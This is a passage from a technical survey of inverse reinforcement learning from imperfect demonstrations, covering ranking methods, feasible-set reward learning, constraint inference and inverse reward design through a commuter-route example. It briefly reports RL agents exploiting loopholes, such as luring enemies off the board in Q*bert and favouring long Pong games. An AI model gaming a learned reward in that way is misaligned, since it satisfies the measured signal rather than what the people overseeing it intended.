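Correcting a shared error takes information that the choices don't contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ask for a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, fits a neural-network reward $R$ so that better demonstrations get higher totals:

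$$P(\tau_j \text{ beats } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

This uses the same exponential rule, but it compares two demonstrations at a time instead of comparing one path with all possible paths. It needs no partition function or inner loop, and reinforcement learning runs only once, after the reward is fitted.

If someone who has tried all three roads ranks the shortcut first, the main road second and the riverside road last, then a turn must count for less than two minutes, however rarely the shortcut appears in the record. This contradicts the 2.28 minutes that MaxEnt inferred.

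The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, ranked by true score. It scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games and more than twice as high in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

An agent can score highly even when its learned reward is wrong. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, although its learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

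T-REX tolerates some wrong rankings. On a simulated one-legged robot, its performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In another test, paid online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations. Their majority judgements were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrators in five of the eight games. But rankings can also contain shared errors, for example if everyone wrongly believes that the shortcut is slow.

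### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and old recordings may come without rankings. D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), generates the rankings automatically. It first clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone act at random on a growing share of steps. It ranks the clone's trajectories on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour, and gives the rankings to T-REX.

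They also derive a condition under which a learner is sure to beat the demonstrator. With a linear reward whose weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy, so a poor demonstrator is easier to beat. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and the best policy's, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall has to be more than 200 times the largest reward error, so the condition is hard to meet on long tasks.

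D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, two with simulated robots and seven with Atari games. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On the ninth, Pong, it scored −9.5, compared with 14 for the best demonstration. It again did extremely well in Q\*bert by exploiting a known loophole.

Noise adds no information about the rewards when the only decision is which of three roads to take. If D-REX compares the clone's trips with completely random ones, the best-fitting rewards are the logarithms of the commuter's shares, which differ by the same amounts as MaxEnt's rewards. In a long task, however, noise produces many kinds of failure that the demonstrator avoided, and these failures show which features go with bad performance.

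D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes the clone worse can also be false. Suppose all the demonstrations come from drivers who don't know about the shortcut. Their trips average −8.32 under their true weights, but picking a road at random averages −8.06, because a third of random trips use the shortcut. Adding noise therefore improves the clone, but D-REX ranks the noisier trips lower and learns to penalise the shortcut.

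Even when noise does make behaviour worse, D-REX does not account for how much worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, with three demonstrations at different noise levels, D-REX's loss puts the middle one's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle one has 50% noise or 1%. Their alternative estimates an initial reward with AIRL and uses it to score the noisy behaviour. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating noise to performance and trains a new reward to follow that curve.

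On three simulated robots, the new rewards had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. Policies trained on the new rewards improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. A real robot also learned a table-tennis stroke with 40% more topspin than the stroke it was shown. But the first reward estimate comes from the demonstrations, so an error they share can carry over into the final reward.

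### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When the demonstrations come from several people, the differences between them are informative. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone has the same true weights $\theta$, but that demonstrator $i$ acts on biased weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$ and with their own inverse temperature $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

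The learner fits all of these parameters together. The gradient for $\theta$ is the usual difference between demonstrated and expected features, summed over demonstrators with weights $\beta_i$, so more consistent demonstrators have more influence. If a demonstrator's reward, measured with their own estimated reward function, is lower than the model predicts, the learner lowers their $\beta_i$.

Using a separate $\beta$ for each driver removes the error that came from pooling the trips of two drivers of unequal consistency, which made a turn look as bad as 2.7 minutes instead of 2.28. Separating individual biases $\epsilon_i$ from the shared weights $\theta$ is harder, because the learner could set $\theta$ to zero and explain each person entirely by their own bias. The practical version penalises large biases to prevent this. If everyone has the same bias, however, the learner minimises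 the penalty by putting that bias into $\theta$, and so treats it as a true preference.

In a simulated lunar landing with noisy, biased demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, while IQ-Learn achieved 0.68 times as much. In a grid world, IRLEED improved on MaxEnt by an average of 30%. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each grid-world demonstrator's bias independently around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out and the experiment did not test a bias shared by all demonstrators. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee IRLEED will estimate the reward better than standard methods.

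IRLEED requires only a record of who produced each demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same information but defines a person's skill as the share of their recorded actions that come from an optimal policy. The rest come from a poor policy that all the demonstrators share. The method trains a classifier to predict who took each action. Actions typical of skilled people are probably good, and people who take many good actions are probably skilled, so the method alternates between estimating how good the actions are and how skilled the people are.

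This procedure alone cannot identify which of the two policies is the good one, just as behaviour alone cannot show whether a person is pursuing their preferences or acting against them. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about at least one action, though a wrong answer could reverse all the scores. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal actions, even when these made up just 5% to 15% of each person's data. The method scores each action but does not estimate what people want.

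### Extra trips that nobody has labelled

A learner may have a few expert trips and many others of unknown quality. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe MESSI, a method first published in 2015 that adds such trips to MaxEnt. It maximises the likelihood of the expert trips minus a multiple of

$$\sum_{\zeta,\zeta'} s(\zeta,\zeta')\,\big(\theta\cdot f(\zeta)-\theta\cdot f(\zeta')\big)^2$$

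where $s$ measures how similar two trips are. The penalty discourages rewards that score similar trips very differently. Nobody has to rate the extra trips, but someone has to choose the similarity measure.

In a highway simulation, the expert avoided collisions but always stayed on the left, although the true reward did not require this. MESSI received one expert trip and 20 others. It drove more safely than MaxEnt once about 15% of the extra trips came from drivers with the expert's reward. When none of them did, it drove worse than MaxEnt, and adding more trips made its driving even worse.

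### Ruling out rewards with declared error bounds

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how people make mistakes. Instead, someone declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner then discards every reward under which the shortfall would be larger. If $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the rewards that remain satisfy

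$$\max_d\, r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

where the maximum is over all achievable occupancy measures. The maximum looks awkward, but a standard result in linear programming removes it. The condition holds exactly when there are state values $v$ with

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a] \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

Both inequalities are linear in $r$ and $v$. Each demonstrator adds one constraint of the second kind, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them. A new demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward would make that person's shortfall larger than their bound.

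A learner can sometimes find the right reward from two drivers who both choose poor routes. Suppose each minute carries a penalty of 1 and each awkward turn a penalty of $x$, which is 1 but unknown to the learner. The shortcut then has a total penalty of 9, while the main road and the seven-minute road with three turns each have a total of 10. One driver always takes the main road and the other always takes the three-turn road. The learner is told that neither driver's route is worse than the best one by more than the equivalent of one minute per trip.

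The main road would be more than a minute worse than the shortcut if $x$ were below 1, and so would the three-turn road if $x$ were above 1. That leaves $x = 1$, which makes the shortcut the best route, although neither driver took it. Given equal numbers of trips from both drivers, MaxEnt fits weights of −0.14 per minute and +0.13 per turn. The positive weight implies that the drivers like awkward turns, and a planner using these weights would choose the three-turn road.

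Kim and colleagues prove two general results about what remains. They measure the error by the largest shortfall that truly optimal behaviour $d^*$ could have under any surviving reward. The first result bounds this error by

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big\}$$

where $d$ can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and $\epsilon$ is the same average of their bounds. This is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal.

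The second result doesn't need such a mixture. Instead, for every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose bound is nearly tight under some correct reward. The optimal policy's advantage over that demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one, so that the wrong reward violates the bound. These conditions explain the two drivers, because they require demonstrators to make sufficiently varied mistakes and the declared bounds to be close to their actual shortfalls.

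### Why the other methods can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the first result allows an arbitrarily small error, but MaxEnt or a ranking method remains badly wrong.

In one example where MaxEnt goes wrong, the demonstrators face a single choice between a good action and a bad one. One demonstrator almost always takes the good action and has a small bound on its shortfall. Many others always take the bad action and have a bound of 1, the largest shortfall possible. A bound of 1 rules out no reward function, so these demonstrators have no effect on the feasible-set learner. MaxEnt fits everyone's choices, with each $\beta$ fixed in advance according to the declared bound. As long as the bad demonstrators' $\beta$ is above zero, enough of them will outweigh the good one. If everyone's $\beta$ is 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the bad action look better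 by half the full range of the reward. If the good demonstrator's $\beta$ is 10 and the others' is still 1, it takes 27.

The proof doesn't cover methods like IRLEED, which estimate $\beta$ while fitting the reward. It also lets the feasible-set learner ignore the bad demonstrators, which supplies much of the information the learner needs.

The example for ranking methods has three actions: the best, the middling and the worst. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middling one, and one always takes the worst. The learner's data rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last, but don't compare the best demonstrator with the middling two. Two of the three comparisons favour the middling action, so T-REX's loss gives it all the reward. A single comparison between the best demonstrator and a middling one would put the best action first. The feasible-set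 learner gets equivalent information from the best demonstrator's bound of zero.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

The main experiment uses a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Demonstrators who don't know about a portal walk instead, which is the same kind of mistake as not knowing about a road. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

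| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers of portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, more data barely helps MaxEnt, because most demonstrators walk past any given portal. The feasible-set method combines what the different demonstrators know. It uses the same bound of 0.1 for all of them, so in this setting it doesn't need information about which ones are more skilled.

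A weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero. Constant rewards also satisfy every constraint, so Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be poor. This baseline is extra information that MaxEnt doesn't receive.

The same issue affects their test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer called a series of tools, such as "add" or "divide". Five demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. MaxEnt averaged 32%, worse than chance. But the poor baseline in this test was an answer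 with "unknown" in place of every tool, so the feasible-set method was trained to give low scores to the same mistake the demonstrators made.

### When the bounds are wrong

Declaring a bound is harder than ranking two trips, because it requires estimating how far someone's behaviour is from the best, in units of a still unknown reward. The recovery results assume that no bound excludes the correct rewards.

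If both bounds in the two-driver example are too loose, at two minutes each, the penalty for a turn, $x$, could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.5 minutes. If both are too tight, at half a minute each, no value of $x$ satisfies them, so the mistake is easy to see. But errors in opposite directions can go unnoticed. With bounds of half a minute for the main-road driver and two minutes for the other, the only value that satisfies both is the wrong one, $x = 1.5$.

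When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking both validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. Checking performance requires an independent way to judge behaviour, which people who need to infer a reward may not have.

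## Dangers that the demonstrations never show

An independent way to judge behaviour matters most where a mistake could kill someone, but demonstrations are usually missing there because careful people keep away. Their absence is hard to interpret. A road may have no recorded trips because it is deadly, because nobody needed it, or because it did not exist yet.

Suppose a cliff road opens on the second commuter's map. It takes seven minutes and has no awkward turns, but it is collapsing into the sea, and anyone who drives on it will probably die. The commuter knows this and never takes it, so the recorded shares stay at 50%, 40% and 10%.

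### A fast road that nobody takes

A learner whose only features are minutes and turns cannot distinguish the cliff road from an excellent shortcut. It must still match the averages of 9.4 minutes and 0.4 turns, but it now spreads the probability over four routes.

| Route | Minutes | Awkward turns | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
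| Riverside road | 12 | 0 | 10% | 28% |
| Cliff road | 7 | 0 | 0% | 12% |

The fitted weights are +0.169 per minute and +1.03 per turn. No demonstrated trip uses the fastest road on the map, and the model can account for that only by assigning a higher reward to longer trips. A car following the fitted policy would take the cliff road about once in every eight trips. The matching guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers only minutes and turns.

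Suppose the model also has a feature that marks the cliff road as dangerous. The feature's demonstrated average is zero, but its average under the model is the cliff road's predicted share, which is above zero at any finite weight. The averages never match, so the likelihood has no finite maximum, as with the commuter who took route A every morning. The weights on minutes and turns approach their old values, but the danger weight keeps growing. The size of the penalty depends on when the optimiser stops, or on how strongly the learner discourages large weights.

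For instance, suppose the learner maximises the total log-probability of the record minus the absolute value of the danger weight. With $n$ trips in the record, the best weight gives the cliff road a predicted share of $1/n$, which amounts to one expected cliff trip in a record of that length.

| Trips in the record | Predicted share of the cliff road | Danger weight | Equivalent extra driving |
|---|---|---|---|
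| 100 | 1% | −5.99 | 8.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −8.59 | 10.8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −10.93 | 13.6 minutes |

Even with 10,000 recorded trips, a planner that maximised this reward would risk death to save 14 minutes. The trips contain no evidence that would correct this, because nobody gave up more than five minutes to avoid the cliff.

The cliff road might instead open after training. Every path in the training world then has a danger total of zero, so both terms of the danger weight's gradient are zero and the weight stays at its initial value, usually zero. With the old weights of −0.805 per minute and −1.833 per turn, the model predicts that 85% of trips will use the new road, and a planner would choose it every time.

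### Reading avoidance as a ban

When the model expects most drivers to take a road and none of them do, that looks like evidence of a rule against it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method. They take the reward as known and look for a set $C$ of forbidden states, actions or features. Paths that break a rule have zero probability, and the rest keep the exponential form:

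$$P(\zeta\mid C) = \frac{\exp R(\zeta)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\zeta'\text{ allowed by }C}\exp R(\zeta')$$

The rewards of the recorded trips are fixed, so a ban can make the record more likely only by shrinking $Z(C)$. The best ban removes the most probability from the original model without ruling out any demonstration. Banning the cliff road removes 85% of the probability, which makes every recorded trip 6.6 times as likely. Ten recorded trips together are about 150 million times as likely with the ban as without it.

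Banning a state avoids the arbitrary penalties in the table, because a ban has no size to estimate. It also doesn't need a danger feature, because every state can have its own ban. But a ban on one crumbling road doesn't extend to the next unless a feature links them, and the method cannot ban a road that was missing from the training map.

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a known reward, so in their experiment with people they first learned one from walks across an empty floor. They then put an obstacle in the way and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It banned only some of the blocked squares, but enough to make entering any part of the obstacle unlikely. It also banned three clear squares.

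Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had used the stricter rule that any path that scores better than the expert's on the task's objective must violate a constraint. Their method samples such paths and identifies a guaranteed part of the forbidden region. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank candidate constraints by how much of the behaviour missing from the demonstrations each one explains.

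The ranking matters because people leave most possible behaviour untried, and nearly all of that untried behaviour is harmless. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that with no limit on the candidate bans, the learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations by forbidding everything absent from them. Their learner therefore adds one ban at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. With their threshold of 0.1, it bans a road if the model expected at least 9.5% of trips to use it and none did. It does not ban a pointless 20-minute detour, because the model expects almost nobody to take one.

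The learner can still make errors when the sample is small. Before the cliff road opened, the model predicted that 10% of trips would use the riverside road. A record of ten trips has a 35% chance of including none on that road, and the learner would then ban it even though it is safe. One reckless driver can cause the opposite error, because a single recorded trip along the cliff road prevents the learner from ever banning that road. A penalty handles such a driver better, because the trip only makes the best-fitting danger weight finite.

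### Rules that hold across tasks

Later work extended the idea to problems where nobody can list the states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, and its title has become the name of the field. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. The learner finds the best policy under its current rules, forbids whatever that policy does that the expert never did, and repeats until the policy imitates the expert. They note that most methods assume a known reward, because many combinations of rewards and rules explain the same behaviour. Two-thirds of the 18 methods in their summary table are for demonstrations that cover the whole environment.

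The survey also distinguishes hard constraints, which apply to every trip, from soft ones, which apply only to the average across trips. A soft limit of 1% would permit the cliff road on one trip in a hundred.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, argue that learning from one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, instead of only what is unsafe. Maximum entropy makes this worse because a policy that randomises puts some probability on every state it can reach, so the learner gains a little by forbidding each state the expert didn't visit. The resulting rules may be harmless in the original task but can make a new one impossible.

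One remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in the same place. A lane that is useless for commuting may be the obvious route for a delivery driver. If the driver uses it, the lane is safe, and if the driver takes a longer route instead, that is further evidence that the lane should be banned. The method looks for one rule that explains what the experts avoided across all the tasks.

Identifying the rule exactly is much harder. Kim, Swamy and colleagues show that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, provided that the rule reduces each expert's reward and no policy is a mixture of the others. On the Pittsburgh map, that would take 900,000 policies. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. For a single task, they guarantee that the learned policy earns at least the expert's reward and violates the true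 rule only slightly more than the expert does, with the excess shrinking as training continues. This is useful in the training task but doesn't ensure that the learned rule will be right in a new one.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested whether experts with different preferences help in the same way. On a small grid with forbidden water tiles, some simulated experts preferred grass and others preferred rocks. Their method infers both groups' preferences along with the shared rules. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, it found 96% of the forbidden tiles on average, but 13% of the tiles it banned were harmless. A version that assumed everyone had the same preferences did almost as well, at 94% and 14%. Most of the false bans fell on tiles that neither group had a reason to visit. The rate of false bans rose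 slightly when the grid grew without more demonstrations.

### Imagining the better route

When a robot's dynamics are unknown, the learner also has to find out which other actions would have earned more reward than the expert's. Trying them on the robot could be dangerous, so Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, test them in a learned model. They fit the model to safe demonstrations, add random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions, and simulate the results. They score each altered stretch by adding its reward to the estimated value of the state where it ends. If the score is higher than the expert's, the learner treats the altered stretch as forbidden.

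If the altered stretch were allowed, the expert could have followed it and then continued optimally, which would have beaten the expert's own trajectory. That contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal, so some step in the altered stretch must break a rule.

In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden area overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The main competing method scored 0.43, even though it also had data from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with that competitor. Routes planned with its learned maze maps still spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas. Some of this came from the controller cutting corners, which also happened with the true map in three of the four mazes.

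The argument assumes a known reward and an expert who is optimal and knows every option. If every recorded trip came from the drivers who had never heard of the shortcut and barely minded turns, the model with their true weights would still give the shortcut a probability of 80%. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, banning the shortcut would therefore make each recorded trip five times as likely, which is nearly as strong as the evidence against the cliff road. Avoiding an option is evidence of a ban only if the people in the record knew about the option and would otherwise have wanted it.

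### Planning for the worst

A danger absent from the training world calls for a different approach, because nobody had the chance to avoid it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The engineer tests it on maps with only those surfaces, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward gives no useful information about lava, but a robot that takes it literally will drive straight through.

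They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, valid only for the worlds the engineer had in mind. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the robot should consider it just as plausible. One of their two approximations uses MaxEnt IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world under the written reward, pretends that $\beta$ expert demonstrations had those feature averages $\tilde\mu$, and updates a prior over the true weights:

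$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\mu)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde\mu)}{Z(\theta)^\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the engineer. No path in the training world contains lava, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor $Z$, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary MaxEnt also leaves such a weight at its starting value, but it returns a single number, which doesn't show that the data gave no information about the weight.

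Planning for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir do, would ignore this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights and choose the route whose worst case is best:

$$\zeta^* = \arg\max_\zeta\,\min_i\;\theta_i\cdot f(\zeta)$$

Suppose the cliff road opens after training and the prior for its danger weight is uniform from −10 to +10. The cliff road scores −5.63 on average, which is better than the main road's −8.05. In the worst case it scores −15.63, so the cautious planner stays on the main road. If the prior ran only from −2 to +2, the worst case would be −7.63 and the planner would choose the cliff road. The cautious planner's choice therefore depends on the width of the prior, which the demonstrations cannot help to set.

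A cautious planner also needs a reference point, because adding the same constant to a feature on every route can change which route has the best worst case, though it makes no difference to a planner that maximises expected reward. In preliminary tests, the best reference was the average features from the training world, which in effect makes the robot prefer what it already knows. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for the whole route, because the sample of weight vectors then needs to include only one that penalises lava, rather than one that penalises every doubtful surface at once.

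*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights, and lists worst-case planning as one way to do so.

In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The cautious robot avoided it reliably when its sensors had a separate indicator for each surface. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements and no lava indicator, as long as the written reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had never seen lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, which removed the evidence that the surface was unfamiliar.

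The main drawback of this approach is that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. If the new seven-minute road were a safe tunnel marked by an unfamiliar feature, the planner would reject it just as it rejects the cliff road, and the commuter would lose three minutes on every trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give the pot of gold example, expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

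### Recorded failures and written rewards

Instead of interpreting silence, a learner can look for data about the danger itself. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that learns from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. The policy still has to match the average features of the successes, but its objective becomes

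$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $H$ is causal entropy and $z_k$ is the difference between the policy's average for feature $k$ and the failures' average. The learned weights $w_k$ reward the policy for being unlike the failures. The algorithm concentrates on the successes first and gives more attention to the failures later. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a version with a deep network.

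An accident on the cliff road would give the learner direct evidence about the danger feature, which ordinary trips cannot provide if the road is new. The method can use that evidence only if danger is among the learner's features. If the learner counts only minutes and turns, the successful trips already fix both averages, so every policy that matches them is equally unlike the accident on those features, and the cliff road would keep its 12% probability.

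Brown and colleagues point out that Shiarlis and colleagues' method needs someone to label which demonstrations failed, and needs a reward that is linear in known features. An earlier method, from 2011, also required people to sort the failures into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. It is reasonable to ask for such labels when a robot drops blocks, but for fatal accidents the shortage of examples is a much bigger problem than the labelling.

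But designers often know what the danger is and can write it into the reward. For example, they can penalize a self-driving car for collisions directly, without having to infer from human driving that collisions are bad. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo trained a driving policy on over 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. They sorted their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the training data covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding the rewards cut failures by more than 38%.

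That is good evidence that large amounts of ordinary driving do not teach a car enough about rare situations. It also counts against relying on inferred rewards for safety, since the improvement came from hand-written rewards. But about three-fifths of the failures in the hardest scenarios remained, and a written penalty helps only with dangers that somebody thought of.

### Robots that ask

People can also describe a danger without going near it, if they know that the robot is unsure. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the teacher was busy with the cup. In their model, each feature has its own inverse temperature:

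$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\zeta)\Big)$$

If $\beta_i$ is zero, the weight $\theta_i$ has no effect on the demonstrations, and they contain no evidence about it.

To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursue the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it refits the reward, it assumes that people attended to that feature in the new demonstrations and to the others in the old ones.

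Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test movements. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

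Most of this difference depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanation did change what people did. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload, and they didn't prefer it overall. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study did not test the effect of mistaken diagnoses.

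Variation between demonstrations is a poor guide to dangers that never came up. If the map has a cliff road and everyone avoids it, the danger feature is zero on every trip, and the robot correctly concludes that drivers were paying attention to danger. But the feature is also zero when the map has no cliff road, whether drivers are careful or careless. Comparing them with simulated demonstrators can't show which they are, so the robot has no statistical reason to ask about danger.

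*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two movements the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, much as inverse reward design leaves the value of lava uncertain. The robot then chooses the questions expected to reduce its uncertainty most and tells the person which features to consider.

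In simulation, this method beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, discarding the unreliable beliefs and naming the feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the robot again received the correct list of neglected features. In simulations with one neglected feature, naming it improved the learned reward early on but later made it worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

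Questions are especially useful for learning about dangers, because nobody has to carry out the options. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real arm performing arbitrary ones would be unsafe, and a safety filter would let people see only acceptable behaviour. They cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who warn in a 2026 position paper that reward models calibrated on filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

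Asking the commuter one question can also establish more than all their recorded trips. The penalty for the cliff road estimated from ten thousand trips was equivalent to 13.6 minutes of driving, and that figure came mostly from the regulariser. If the commuter says they would rather drive for an hour on a safe road than for seven minutes along the cliff, and the answer is reliable, the penalty must be worth at least 53 minutes. Someone still has to think of asking about the cliff. In both studies by Merker and colleagues, the researchers supplied the list of candidate features, and the language model could only remove features from it.
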